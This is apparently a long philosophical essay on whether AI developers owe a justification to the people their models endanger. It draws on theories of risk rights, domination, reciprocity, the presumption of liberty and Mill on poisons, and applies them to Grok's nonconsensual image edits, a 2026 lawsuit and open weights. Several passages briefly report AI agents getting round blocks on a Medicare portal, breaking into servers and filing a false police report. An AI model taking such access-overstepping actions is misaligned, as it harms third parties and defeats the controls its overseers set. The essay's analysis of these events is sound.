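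Thomson herself rejected the Risk Thesis. It implies that driving past someone, at a one-in-ten-million risk of killing them, infringes their rights, and she counted this against it. McCarthy uses Thomson's account to reach a conclusion she didn't accept.

McCarthy applies the account to risks by measuring a risk's burden as the size of the harm multiplied by its probability. A 10 percent chance of a ten-unit harm is then as great a burden as a 1 percent chance of a hundred-unit harm, or the certainty of a one-unit harm. The greater the burden, the more good is needed to justify the risk. An ordinary drive needs very little, while speeding needs something like having to get a badly injured passenger to hospital. He thinks that normally no amount of good would justify exposing someone to high levels of radiation without her consent.

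He also holds that people who are about to infringe a right should first seek the holder's consent, unless doing so would be unduly burdensome. With risks it often is, because there are too many people to ask or nobody knows who they are. xAI could not practically have asked every woman with a photograph on the internet. But when a woman told Grok that it didn't have her permission, that difficulty no longer applied to her, because she had already refused consent.

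McCarthy's view supports the first premise better than the third. Apart from the duty to seek consent, it requires only that the good be large enough, which a deployer could satisfy without telling anyone anything. A different argument is needed to show that deployers owe reasons to the people at risk.

### Safe options and other people's power

One view, held by John Oberdiek, is that risks affect a person's autonomy. According to Maheshwari and Nyholm's *Dominating Risk Impositions* (2022), Oberdiek compares imposing a risk to laying death traps in someone's way. A trap removes a safe option even if the person never walks into it, and whoever lays it claims an authority over the person's life that belongs to that person.

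Oberdiek's comparison of imposing a risk to setting a trap, which takes away a safe option, describes what Grok did to people who were never in any of the pictures. After late December 2025, a woman could no longer post a holiday photograph on X without much fear that a stranger would ask the platform's own chatbot to undress her in public. The comparison is less helpful when a model makes an engineered pandemic slightly more likely, because everything a person might do becomes very slightly more dangerous and it is harder to say which option she loses.

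Maheshwari and Nyholm think his account also leaves out what is wrong with having that kind of power over people. They start with Chandler, Arizona, where a Google company was testing self-driving taxis in 2018. Some residents threw rocks at the cars and slashed their tyres. One man, whose ten-year-old son had nearly been hit, told a reporter, "I do not want to be their real-world mistake". His wife complained that nobody had asked them whether they wanted to take part.

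Maheshwari and Nyholm interpret this as a complaint about domination, which in the republican tradition of political philosophy means having the power to interfere in another person's choices at will and with impunity. A slave with a kind master is unfree even if the master never interferes, because he could. Likewise, the families in Chandler had a complaint even if no car ever hit them, because the company decided how dangerous their streets would be without giving them a say.

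For Maheshwari and Nyholm, acting with impunity includes not having to justify yourself to your victims. This supplies the missing support for the third premise. If a company can endanger people without having to justify itself to them, their safety depends on its goodwill. Requiring that justification is one way to reduce the dependence. In *Ethical risk for AI*, Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025) apply the idea to AI systems. They distinguish people who make decisions about a system's risks from people who are exposed to them, and hold the decision-makers responsible to those exposed for the risks they impose.

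Domination comes in degrees, and AI companies don't act with complete impunity. Hugging Face called the police, and governments and private citizens have gone to court. The problem is worse when a developer deploys a system only internally, because people can't contest a risk they have never heard of.

The account has a weakness as a way of deciding which risks are acceptable. Maheshwari and Nyholm first suggest that a dominating risk is likely to be impermissible whatever its benefits. They then consider the objection that someone who throws a frisbee in a park also puts strangers at risk without asking them. They reply that this may involve some domination, but that the benefits often outweigh it. If benefits can outweigh domination in the park, a developer can argue that they do in its own case. The account is more persuasive about why the developer has to make that argument to the people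 at risk, and why those people should have some role in the decision.

### Driving, cooking and making toast

The main objection to a right against risk, which philosophers call the problem of paralysis, is that it would forbid nearly everything. Driving, for example, can kill a pedestrian. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, gives the example of a man who makes toast, which carries a chance of perhaps one in billions of starting a fire that kills his neighbour. Surely the neighbour has no right that he not make toast. Sune Holm, in *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, examines two responses. One is to set a threshold below which a risk doesn't violate a right. The other is to accept that rights aren't absolute, as McCarthy does, and to say that infringing them creates a duty to compensate.

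The obvious fix, that a risk infringes a right only if it exceeds some threshold, fails in two kinds of case. Suppose the threshold is a one-in-500,000 chance of death. Someone could then put one bullet in one of 100,000 six-chambered revolvers, pick a revolver at random, spin the cylinder and fire it at a sleeping stranger. The risk is one in 600,000, so under this threshold he infringes no right. Yet it seems that a bystander would be justified in stopping him by force.

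The other kind of case involves many people. In McCarthy's example, a character called Smith wants to get rid of a noxious chemical cheaply. If he dumps it in a pond, one neighbour bears a one-in-100,000 risk of death. If he pours it into a river, a million people each bear a one-in-a-million risk. The expected number of deaths is 0.00001 for the pond and one for the river, which makes the river a hundred thousand times worse. Yet a threshold set between the two individual risks would rule out the pond and permit the river.

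A developer that releases a model worldwide is in the position of the man at the river. If a release added a one-in-ten-million risk of death for each of eight billion people, the expected number of deaths would be 800. That is the same individual risk that seemed too trivial to mention when it came from a passing car. (Whether one may add up small risks to many people in this way is disputed, especially by philosophers who think that an act must be justifiable to each person separately.)

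McCarthy therefore does without a threshold. He holds that making toast infringes the neighbour's right, but so slightly that the pleasure of toast justifies it. The philosopher Smith finds this jarring, since a right that a wish for toast can override doesn't seem worth much. He also thinks McCarthy can't explain why playing Russian roulette on the neighbour with a huge number of revolvers is worse than making toast. McCarthy's answer is that the roulette player intends to impose a risk, while the toast-maker only foresees one. Smith replies with the example of a man whose toaster is broken, and who agrees to play the game on his neighbour because a third party will make him a slice of toast in return. The man only wants toast, but what he does is hardly better than playing for the thrill. This counts against any company that relies heavily on not having intended a harm, because being willing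 to endanger people for a trivial gain is almost as bad as wanting to endanger them.

Smith's solution is to measure risk by how much explanation the harm would need. If the toaster killed the neighbour, we would ask about the wiring and why nobody put the fire out. If the roulette player killed him, nothing would need explaining, because the bullet had to be in one of the chambers. Smith proposes that we have a right against actions that could harm us as one of their normal outcomes. Spreading a risk over many people doesn't change whether it passes this test, because if it would be quite normal for some member of an equally exposed group to be harmed, it would be quite normal for any one of them to be harmed.

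Smith's test works well for Grok. Nobody needs a special explanation of how a public tool that alters photographs on request came to make a sexual picture of a stranger, so every woman whose photographs it could alter had a claim against xAI before anyone used them. But the test gives an odd result for biological weapons. A pandemic started with a model's help would need a great deal of explanation, because the attacker would have had to complete all the other steps without being caught. Taken alone, the test might therefore imply that releasing the model infringed nobody's right, however many people the pandemic killed. Smith allows that we might also have a right against probable harms, but a pandemic may be both improbable and abnormal.

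For AI, then, McCarthy's sliding scale seems the better reply to the problem of paralysis, because it takes the size of the harm into account. It implies that making toast slightly infringes the neighbours' rights, which sounds odd but doesn't stop anyone from making it. People also don't have to explain themselves to their neighbours before making toast, because the neighbours make it too and already know the reasons. Nobody outside a frontier AI developer knows its reasons in this way, so the developer can't skip the explanation on the same grounds.

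### Allowing the risk and paying for the harm

The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick took the problem seriously because he held a very strict view of rights. His *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) devotes a chapter to prohibition, compensation and risk. According to a Stockholm University summary of the debate, he discusses two solutions, which are to allow risky acts and compensate the people whose rights they end up violating, or to ban such acts. The summary concludes that neither is entirely satisfactory.

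Allowing the act and paying compensation afterwards works reasonably well where the harm is limited and someone can trace it to its source, as when a company pays to clean up a server. A company can't compensate people who have died, and after a catastrophe it might be unable to pay the survivors either. A promise to pay also does little for victims who can't prove which model helped the attacker. People who are frightened but never hurt get nothing under this arrangement, though the fear may have changed how they live.

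According to the Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023), Nozick argued that a dominant protection agency may stop people from enforcing their own rights, because private enforcement puts everyone nearby at risk of open conflict, or at least in fear of it. But the agency must compensate the people it stops. Applied to AI, this would shift the burden of compensation to the objectors. If the public blocked a release as too risky, it might owe something to those who lost by the decision.

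It isn't clear that a developer could claim under this principle. Smith reports that Nozick distinguished roulette from mining, running trains and driving because roulette has no value for society and is not a normal or important part of people's lives. Releasing a frontier model may well have value for society, but the developer still has to show that it does. The appeal to normality is weaker still. Smith objects that making toast would be fine even if hardly anyone owned a toaster, and that lethal lotteries wouldn't become acceptable in a society where they were customary. For the same reason, a developer can't justify a release by pointing out that every other laboratory releases models.

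### A system that benefits the people at risk

Hansson starts from the premise that people have a right not to be put at risk, and asks when others may override it. As Maheshwari and Nyholm report his answer, others may expose someone to a risk if and only if the risk is part of a shared system of risk-taking that benefits the person exposed. A large benefit to other people is not enough. He also requires the system to be equitable. For example, drivers endanger me, but I benefit from being able to drive, or at least from food transported by road.

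Jeb, the farmer who lost an arm to debris from an airliner, is a difficult case for this view. He never flies, so if the system is air travel, he gets no benefit from it and his exposure is unacceptable. But he may benefit from modern transport as a whole, since perhaps his doctor's equipment arrived by air. Almost any risk will pass the test if we define the system broadly enough.

An AI developer has an obvious interest in counting the benefits of AI in general when it justifies a particular system. Grok's image editing did nothing for the women it digitally undressed, but AI in general may give them better medicine. A sensible restriction is that if a company can remove one part of a system without losing the benefits of the rest, that part must be justified on its own. Medical research did not depend on a public account that edited photos of strangers to put them in bikinis. The restriction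 is less decisive for a model's knowledge of virology, since the same knowledge may help to develop vaccines, and removing it could also deprive the people at risk of a benefit.

Hansson's test also depends on who gets the benefits. A farmer with no internet connection would be exposed to an engineered pathogen like everyone else. He might eventually gain from drugs that AI helped discover, but the test requires the developer to give some reason to think those drugs will reach him. Maheshwari and Nyholm would also require that the system not involve domination. On their view, benefits alone wouldn't be enough if the developer decided by itself which risks the farmer should bear.

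### Are the risks of frontier AI reciprocal?

Driving seems acceptable partly because drivers endanger one another to about the same extent. Fletcher (1972), in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, built an account of liability on this idea, which he called the paradigm of reciprocity. Under it, a court compares the risks the two parties imposed on each other, and a defendant who caused an injury by imposing a non-reciprocal risk has to pay unless he has an excuse. Two pilots in the same sky put each other at roughly equal risk, but a pilot imposes a non-reciprocal risk on people on the ground, who don't endanger the aircraft. Fletcher contrasted reciprocity with the paradigm of reasonableness, which assigns liability by weighing costs and benefits, and thought that reciprocity gave individuals more protection.

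On this test, most third parties are in Jeb's position. A patient whose records are on a government server poses no risk to OpenAI comparable to the risk OpenAI's agents pose to her. Developers might answer that they run the same risks as everyone else, since a pandemic would kill their own staff too. But they are endangering themselves along with other people, just as a man who fills a crowded lift with petrol fumes endangers both himself and passengers who have done nothing to him.

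Some AI risks are closer to reciprocal. If two companies both use agents that sometimes get into other people's systems, each endangers the other, much as drivers do. Frontier developers also impose risks on one another, and people who use chatbots every day contribute a little to the demand that funds AI development. But their contribution is tiny compared with that of the company that trains and runs the model, and many people don't use chatbots.

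Reciprocity alone can't justify imposing a risk. Maheshwari and Nyholm imagine two drunk drivers who put each other in equal danger, and each still wrongs the other. Two developers that released dangerous systems at the same rate would be no more justified, and they would also endanger the rest of us, who impose no such risk in return.

In *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, Slavny (2024) goes further and finds no compelling moral rationale for Fletcher's principle. He argues that two other considerations override it: how far each party could have avoided the risk, and who benefits from the activity. For frontier AI, these mostly support the same conclusion as reciprocity. Developers can test a system, restrict it or decline to release it, while third parties can do little except stay offline, which would not protect them from a biological virus. The benefits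 are more widely shared, because users gain as well as shareholders, and some third parties gain indirectly. That could give users a reason to bear part of the cost of compensation, perhaps through higher prices, but it gives the people who are harmed no reason to bear it.

### The lawsuit of 12 November 2026

There is a good case that the deployer owes a justification, but in court the people who object usually have to make their case first. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They asked a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News. One of the plaintiffs' leaders said in Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced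 AI* (2026) that the freeze should last until the technology is under control and Americans "have a say and a stake in its future". The second condition is close to what Maheshwari and Nyholm would ask for.

Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other three groups allege in their complaint that the companies have no realistic plan to prevent further harm and no reliable way to control their systems. Besides the break-ins in July and at the Medicare portal, they allege that AI agents tried to hack a university's digital library, submitted a false report to the Philadelphia police and got past a paywall around vote counts in Georgia. The plaintiffs would have to prove these allegations.

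Much of the complaint consists of the companies' own warnings. It quotes Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, saying in 2015 that AI would probably lead to the end of the world. It also cites Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who put the risk of AI going "really, really badly" at about 25 percent, and a Google DeepMind paper about harms that could "permanently destroy humanity".

These statements make it very hard for the companies to say that nobody could have foreseen a catastrophe. They also strengthen the demand for reasons, since a person who believes there is a one-in-four chance of disaster and carries on should explain that choice to everyone else. They are much weaker as evidence of how large the danger is. Amodei's figure is a personal estimate about the whole future of AI. It doesn't measure how much any particular model would add to the danger, or how much a freeze at five companies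 would reduce it.

The plaintiffs also have to show they are entitled to sue. They rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, under which private parties can sue only if they have lost money or property. That is probably why the groups say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat from AI. This is an odd substitute for the complaint the philosophers have been defending, that the companies are putting everyone's life at risk. The suit also accuses the companies of creating a public nuisance, meaning a harm to public health or the public's enjoyment of property. Lawyers had already expressed doubts about suits of this kind in September, in Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?*

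The companies have the best evidence about the models. If the plaintiffs can't obtain it, or if it doesn't settle the matter, they lose and the public continues to bear the risk. A pretrial order to stop would instead place the burden of uncertainty on the companies and on people who would have benefited from the new models.

The Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that Meta declined to comment on the suit and the other companies did not immediately respond. But OpenAI had responded to a similar demand from Florida, which asked a judge in September to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. A spokesperson said the company had paused training of its most capable models until it had more safeguards, and that it wanted industry-wide policies.

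Eight other states sued OpenAI in October, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others. They want an order barring the company from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that those models are aligned with human values. The states would have to win their case first, but under such an order OpenAI would have to supply the evidence that a model was aligned. If nobody could tell whether it was, the company could not build it.

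## The presumption of liberty

Under the presumption of liberty, people may act as they choose unless someone shows sufficient reason to stop them. The eight states suing OpenAI would therefore have to provide evidence against its self-improving models, and the company could continue in the meantime. Many arguments against restricting AI depend on this presumption, some of them implicitly.

### What its defenders believe

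John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), the usual starting point, argues that society may coerce people only to prevent harm to others, a rule that later writers named the harm principle. In the last chapter, Mill divides it into two maxims. The first is that people aren't accountable to society for conduct that concerns only themselves. The second is that they are accountable for conduct that damages other people's interests, and society may punish them if it needs to protect itself. Mill adds that harm doesn't always justify interference. For example, whoever wins a competitive examination disappoints the other candidates, but he thinks society should step in only if the winner used fraud, treachery or force.

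The American legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, in *Social Philosophy* (1973), accepts a general presumption against coercion and points out that coercion has bad effects even when it works, such as anxiety and hypocrisy. But in *The Interest in Liberty on the Scales* (1978), he writes that hardly anyone would deny that preventing harm to others, or an unreasonable risk of it, is always a reason for coercion, even if other reasons sometimes outweigh it.

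The example that later defenders of the presumption use most comes from the philosopher Stanley Benn. Alan is sitting on a public beach, splitting pebbles. Betty may ask what he is doing, but he doesn't have to justify it to her. If she handcuffs him or takes the pebbles away, she owes him a justification. She can't reply that he never justified splitting pebbles, because that didn't interfere with her. Gerald Gaus took this to show that people are free by default, and he used it as the basis for a theory in which the state must be able to justify its laws to the people it coerces.

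The example rests on respect for agency, the idea that adults are entitled to run their own lives. Meany (2026) derives the presumption from moral equality in *Liberty Does Not Require Permission*, a restatement written for the libertarian Cato Institute. Meany argues that since nobody has a natural right to rule anyone else, people who restrict peaceful action have to justify the restriction.

*Liberty, Presumption of*, an encyclopedia entry by the economist and political philosopher Anthony de Jasay, argues that the presumption follows from logic and needs no moral premise. Suppose a woman wants to open a workshop and must first prove that there is no sufficient reason against it. She can never finish, because people can always raise another objection, while her opponents need to establish only one. De Jasay concludes that it makes no sense to put the burden of proof on her. He defends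 the presumption of innocence in the same way, arguing that an accuser can prove an accusation but the accused can't disprove every possible version of it.

### Permission by default in policy and law

In technology policy the presumption is often called permissionless innovation, a phrase the policy analyst Adam Thierer popularised in a 2014 book. Under this approach, people may try new technologies without asking permission, and governments deal with problems as they appear. Meany gives the main argument for this without using the phrase. Officials want evidence before they allow an experiment, but sometimes only the experiment can produce that evidence, so a society that requires permission never finds out what it has missed.

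Montana has put a version of the presumption into law. Under the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), government restrictions on owning or using computational resources for lawful purposes must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest" if they infringe people's rights to property and free expression. Computational resources include software, algorithms and machine learning. A compelling interest is one "of the highest order" that the government can't achieve by less restrictive means. The act's examples include stopping fraud and protecting people from those who knowingly distribute harmful deepfakes.

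The act requires little of deployers. The deployer of an AI system that makes consequential decisions and controls critical infrastructure must write a risk management policy, but only after deploying the system. An earlier version of the bill also required shutdown capabilities, but the enacted text doesn't. The Mackinac Center's *Right to compute moves forward in other states*, an article in favour of such laws, still lists a shutdown mechanism among Montana's requirements.

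Similar proposals have done less well elsewhere. New Hampshire's House rejected a constitutional amendment in January 2026 (LegiScan, *NH CACR6*, 2026), and the state's right-to-compute bill went to further study (Citizens Count, *HB 1124 (2026)*, 2026). By August, Ohio's bill had left committee but had not passed the House (Ohio House, *House Bill 392*). States are still passing many other AI laws. Brennen (2026) counted 109 by 1 July in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*.

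So far the clearest effect of Montana's act has been on data centres. When a company proposed one on 5,000 acres at Broadview, more than 7,000 people signed a petition to make such projects subject to a county vote. *How MT's Right to Compute Act stymies data center regulation* (Vanderby, 2026) quotes the chair of the county commission: "We don’t know what we have the power to do." The county's lawyers think the petition may also conflict with the state constitution. Missoula County went ahead with a one-year moratorium in July, according to *Counties take different approaches to data center regulation* (Drew, 2026). But a law that makes officials unsure of their powers can still protect a project, because they may never try a restriction that a court would have upheld.

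### The argument for releasing a model

Applied to AI, the presumption gives developers a short argument:

1. Anyone who interferes with a free act must justify the interference.
2. Releasing software is a free act.
3. So anyone who wants to stop a release must show that it will cause harm, and speculation is not enough.

The first premise is about force, usually the force of law. Even if it is true, a developer might have both a right that the state not block its release and a moral duty to justify the release to the people it endangers. Similarly, a newspaper may be legally free to publish a cruel story about a private person and still owe her reasons for doing so. Someone who accepts the presumption of liberty can therefore accept most of the case for putting the burden of justification on the deployer, as long as nobody turns that burden into a licensing law.

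The premise is also less secure than Benn's example makes it look. Brennan and Freiman (2024), in *How not to argue for the presumption of liberty*, object that the story leaves out every moral concern except Alan's freedom. Any concern will seem to have a presumption in its favour if a story makes it the only relevant one. For example, a story in which only a child's safety was at stake would seem to establish a presumption of safety. Gaus and the philosopher Shaun Nichols ran experiments to show that most people share the intuition, but Brennan and Freiman argue that the results don't establish this. Liberty Matters' *Finding Fault with the Default Theory* adds that people could just as well choose peace or justice as the default. Thomas Hobbes chose obedience to the law, and thought people had liberty where the law set no rule.

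De Jasay's logical argument avoids these objections, but it proves less than he thought. It shows that nobody can answer every conceivable objection, which is a good reason not to require anyone to. But answering particular objections is a finite task. A developer can find out whether a test environment has a route to the internet, or whether its model will help a novice with a given laboratory task.

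The argument also applies to regulators, who can't disprove every possible objection to a ban. De Jasay could reply that every ban faces at least one proven objection, because it stops someone from doing what they want. But that is an objection only if liberty has some value, and he insisted that the presumption doesn't depend on valuing liberty. Respect for agency is a better foundation, though it brings in the moral premise he hoped to avoid.

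### Acts that put other people at risk

The argument has the most trouble with its second premise. Alan's pebbles were no danger to Betty. If chips of stone had been flying into her face, she could fairly have demanded that he justify himself, and few people would have blamed her for taking the pebbles away if he carried on.

Defenders of the presumption build this limit into their definitions. In *The Power of Presumptions*, Barnett (1994) proposed that American courts make the government justify any restriction on the "rightful" exercise of liberty. Meany applies the presumption to peaceful action. De Jasay counts a high enough probability of significant harm to another person as sufficient cause against an act. None of them would let a man point a revolver at a sleeping stranger just because the stranger had not proved that it was loaded.

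Barnett's and de Jasay's versions of the presumption lead to different results when the evidence is poor. Barnett's covers only rightful acts, so someone must first decide whether a release that endangers third parties is rightful, and the presumption can't help with that. De Jasay's covers every act until an objector shows probable harm, so the developer wins whenever the objector can't. De Jasay's version is therefore better for developers. But even he asks only for a specific objection that is probable enough, which is much less than showing that a release will cause harm.

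The word "speculation" in the conclusion obscures this difference. A fear that AI will somehow end badly is speculation. Any estimate of the chance that somebody will use a particular model to start a pandemic is also speculation in a sense, because this has never happened, but the fear behind it comes with a description of how the harm could occur and some evidence about several of the steps. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary, argues that restrictions should meet a minimum threshold of confidence, partly by claiming that the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. That claim has dated quickly, since models helped the novices in Zhang's study a great deal, though not those in the laboratory trial. The evidence is incomplete, but an objector who cites it isn't merely speculating.

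Permissionless innovation has a similar difficulty. Meany borrows Mill's phrase "experiments in living", but Mill's experimenters were mostly experimenting on themselves. OpenAI's July test produced evidence that nobody had before, but Hugging Face had to clean up after it. The argument that only an experiment can supply the evidence is also weaker when a developer could learn much of the same from a properly isolated test or a release to a few partners. The argument is more persuasive for a model's benefits, which often depend on uses the developer would never have thought of, and delay has its own drawbacks.

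### Companies and ordinary market choices

Respect for agency may also give a company less protection than it gives a person. Powers, Faden and Saghai (2012), in *Liberty, Mill, and the Framework of Public Health Ethics*, argue that Mill did not protect all liberties equally. He made freedom of conscience and people's control over their own bodies and minds immune from interference. Some other liberties have a presumption in their favour that other people's rights can outweigh. Most freedoms to buy and sell have no such presumption, because Mill valued liberty chiefly for letting people direct their lives, and few purchases affect that. He called trade "a social act" and defended free trade on the separate ground that it makes goods cheaper and better.

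The state still needs a reason to restrict a market choice, but Powers and colleagues think an ordinary good reason is enough. They quote the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who said he had no political right to drive up Lexington Avenue. A city that makes the street one-way needs a justification, but not one strong enough to override a right. On this view, xAI's freedom to offer an image editor is much like Dworkin's freedom to drive up Lexington Avenue.

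De Jasay objected to this kind of ranking. He wrote that complaining that the presumption protects trivial liberties along with important ones is like complaining that an umbrella keeps the rain off ordinary people as well as the great and the good. If liberties have ranks, someone must have the power to assign them. That worry is reasonable, but refusing to rank liberties gives a company's wish to launch a feature a week early the same initial protection as a person's choice of religion. Business has survived in the United States even though courts there already give speech more protection than most commerce.

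Companies that appeal to Mill also have to argue from their users' liberty. Mill objected to laws that make a product hard to obtain because they infringe the buyer's liberty, and he expressly said that the seller's liberty was not the issue. Developers can often make this argument, since people use chatbots to study, write and make sense of a diagnosis, which can matter a great deal to how they run their lives. A law that took chatbots away from everyone would need far more justification than one that stopped a public account from generating images that undress strangers.

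### The liberty of the people at risk

Restrictions can also protect liberty. In *The Interest in Liberty on the Scales*, Feinberg describes a conflict between two people's liberties as a conflict between their interests in keeping particular options open. He compares options partly by their "fecundity", or how many further options they open up. Banning kidnapping removes one option from kidnappers but protects their potential victims' freedom to go anywhere and do almost anything.

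The same comparison works for Grok. An X user who could no longer ask it to put a stranger in a bikini lost an option that led to very little. Women who stopped posting photographs to avoid such images lost a way of finding work, keeping up with friends and taking part in public life. Someone who cares only about liberty should therefore want the restriction. Comparing liberties is harder when the danger is an engineered pandemic. Death ends all of a person's options, but each person bears only a small chance of it. If developers withheld a useful model, large numbers of people would lose something definite.

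### Open weights

Users' liberty is also a good argument for open weights. AI Frontiers argues that governments should permit powerful open models by default and restrict them only when they pose an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures can't reduce. Otherwise, it warns, everyone will have to rent the most capable models from a few companies, which it calls "digital feudalism". People who have the weights can examine a model for hidden faults, adapt it to their own work and keep their data private. By August 2025, developers had shared more than 140,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models.

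The complaint about domination also applies to the companies that host their models. A developer that can change its terms or cut off a customer at will has power over everyone who relies on it, even if it behaves well. Mill's case for free trade also assumed that dissatisfied buyers could go elsewhere, and open weights give these companies' customers an alternative.

Some defenders go further and treat publishing weights as speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), an American appeals court held that the constitution protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. If weights had the strongest protection that speech gets, a government might have to show a clear and present danger to stop their publication. Feinberg discusses how the American Civil Liberties Union applied that test to obscenity, arguing that the state should not suppress obscene material without clear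 evidence that it caused harm. Under such a test, a government could stop few releases of open weights, since the possible harm is usually uncertain and some way off.

The comparison with speech is only partly convincing. Programmers can read source code, while weights are billions of numbers that people download mainly to run the model. A developer can share a lot of knowledge by explaining in a paper how it trained a model, without publishing the weights. The clear and present danger test also suits speech because there is usually time to answer a bad argument before anyone acts on it, whereas nobody else has a chance to object when a model helps someone in private.

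The presumption of liberty assumes that people can change course when new evidence appears. AI Frontiers concedes that this may be impossible with an open model whose dangers come to light after release. Permitting a release by default is a provisional decision for a hosted model but a final one for open weights, so an objector can rebut the presumption only before publication, when the evidence is weakest. The commentary's fallback is to require outside evaluations and a documented decision before release. This seems sensible, although it means the developer must give its reasons first.

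### Feinberg's rule applied to Grok

In *Harm to Others* (1984), Feinberg gave a rule for deciding when the law may prohibit conduct that only risks harm. The graver the possible harm, the less probable it has to be to justify a prohibition, and vice versa. The law must weigh the risk, which combines gravity and probability, against the value of the conduct, because it is reasonable to accept more risk for something useful.

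By early January 2026, it was no longer in doubt that Grok's image editing would cause harm, since anyone could see the pictures on X. Even the conservative estimate works out at about 200,000 sexualised images of women a day. The harm was less grave than death or injury, but it was humiliating and hard to undo, and some of the pictures were of children.

The value of the conduct depends on how broadly it is defined. People use image editors to restore family photographs and remove litter from a beach, and a ban on all image editing would have prevented these uses for no good reason. But the harm came from a much narrower activity, altering pictures of real people to undress or sexualise them without their consent, which had almost no value to weigh against the risk. Feinberg's rule therefore supports stopping that activity at once, by law if the company refused, and leaving the rest of the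 editor alone.

The rule would have led to the same conclusion in December, before the feature became a craze. Large forums for sexual deepfakes already existed, so people were very likely to use a free, public tool to make them. The rule is much less helpful for a model with extensive knowledge of virology. The possible harm is so grave that even a very small probability could justify a restriction, but nobody has a reliable estimate of that probability, and the same knowledge may be valuable to vaccine developers.

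Feinberg also noticed a difficulty with activities such as drinking and owning guns, where most instances are harmless but the total harm is large. More people get hurt if the law permits them all, but a complete ban interferes with many people who have done nothing wrong. He mentions licensing as a middle course but warns that it often has severe difficulties too. Mill had faced the same choice over the sale of poisons.

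### Mill on selling poisons

In his discussion of poisons, Mill accepts that governments may take precautions against crime, but he warns that they can easily abuse this power, because almost anything people legitimately do could make some crime easier. If people bought poison only to commit murder, the state could rightly ban it. But they also buy it for innocent and useful purposes, and a ban would affect honest buyers as well as murderers.

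Mill would let the law require a warning label, because no buyer could want not to know that a substance is poisonous. He would not demand a doctor's certificate for every sale, since that would always be expensive and would sometimes make it impossible to get poison for a legitimate use. He prefers what Jeremy Bentham called "preappointed evidence", meaning evidence that the law requires to be recorded in case of a later dispute. The seller would write down the time of the sale, the buyer's name and address, exactly what was sold and how much, and what the buyer said it was for. If the buyer had no prescription, the law might also require a witness. These rules would delay an honest buyer by a few minutes but make it much harder for a poisoner to escape detection.

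A developer could do something similar for dangerous capabilities. Anyone could use the ordinary model, but people who wanted detailed help with virology or with breaking into computer systems would have to prove their identity, state their purpose and let the developer keep a record. A university or an employer could act as the witness. OpenAI's access programme for security teams is stricter because applicants need the company's approval. This makes it more like the doctor's certificate that Mill rejected as a general requirement. He objected to the burden on honest users, so it matters how quickly the company decides and whether independent researchers have a realistic chance of being approved.

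A developer that hosts its model can watch a series of requests develop and refuse to continue, whereas a Victorian chemist never saw what happened to the arsenic after it left the shop. Mill allowed anyone to intervene against a person who was "evidently preparing to commit a crime", and some requests make the purpose evident. When X limited image creation to paying users on 8 January, it presumably gained better records of who they were. But a request to undress a stranger already shows what the user wants, and X should have refused it.

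Monitoring may intrude on honest users more than the identity check does, because a developer's logs can hold everything a person asked over several months, while a chemist's register holds only a few facts about each sale. Mill also thought that when sellers profit from the abuse of a product, as dealers in strong drink did, the state may demand guarantees from them that would otherwise infringe liberty. That is a good reason for someone outside the company to check how it runs the system and what it does with the records.

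Recorded sales deter people who are afraid of being caught. Mill's poisoner had usually chosen a particular victim and hoped to go on living an ordinary life. Someone willing to start a pandemic may not care what happens afterwards, and by the time investigators looked at the register, the disease could have spread to several countries. For harms like this, a check has to stop the wrong person beforehand, which makes it more like the certificate and harder on honest users. Even then it may not work, because the users in the five cases Anthropic described had disguised the purpose of their research.

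Poison also gets used up and can't be copied. A developer could record the name of everyone who downloads its weights, but the first of them could post a copy publicly, and the register wouldn't list the people who took it. A register also wouldn't prevent some failures of hosted models. The person who set OpenAI's agent to research spending on medicine could have given a true name and an honest purpose, and the agent would still have got round the blocks on the Medicare portal.

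## Precaution under deep uncertainty

Feinberg's rule weighs how grave a harm would be against how probable it is, so it gives little help when nobody knows the probability. People who favour a precautionary principle want protection to start before the evidence is conclusive, partly because they regret past delays. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the example of asbestos, where regulators waited for proof of a link with lung disease and often got it too late to prevent the damage.

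Precaution also differs from ordinary cost-benefit analysis. American presidents since Ronald Reagan have ordered federal agencies to choose the regulations with the greatest expected net benefit. Morgan-Knapp (2015), in *Nonconsequentialist Precaution*, points out that this standard amounts to a view about how cautious regulators should be, and that defenders of precaution want more caution than it requires. Those defenders disagree about how much more cautious regulators should be.

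Decision theorists speak of risk when people know the possible outcomes and their probabilities, of uncertainty when people know the outcomes but have no trustworthy probabilities, and of ignorance when people can't list the outcomes. A biological attack planned with a model's help is a case of uncertainty. The possible behavior of a large number of AI agents on the open internet is partly a case of ignorance.

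### Harm, evidence and action

Most versions of the precautionary principle have three parts: the feared harm, the evidence needed before acting, and the action to take. In Alan Randall's template, which the encyclopedia article describes, if the evidence for a threat exceeds some level E and the threat is graver than some level T, the response should be stronger than some level R. Two people who believe in precaution can still disagree about almost every AI release if one wants a published trial before restricting anything and the other needs only a plausible account of how things could go wrong.

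Governments adopted a mild version of the precautionary principle at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, states facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. They can still decline to act because a measure costs too much. If AI developers followed the same rule, they couldn't defend an unrestricted release merely by pointing out that nobody has proved models help attackers.

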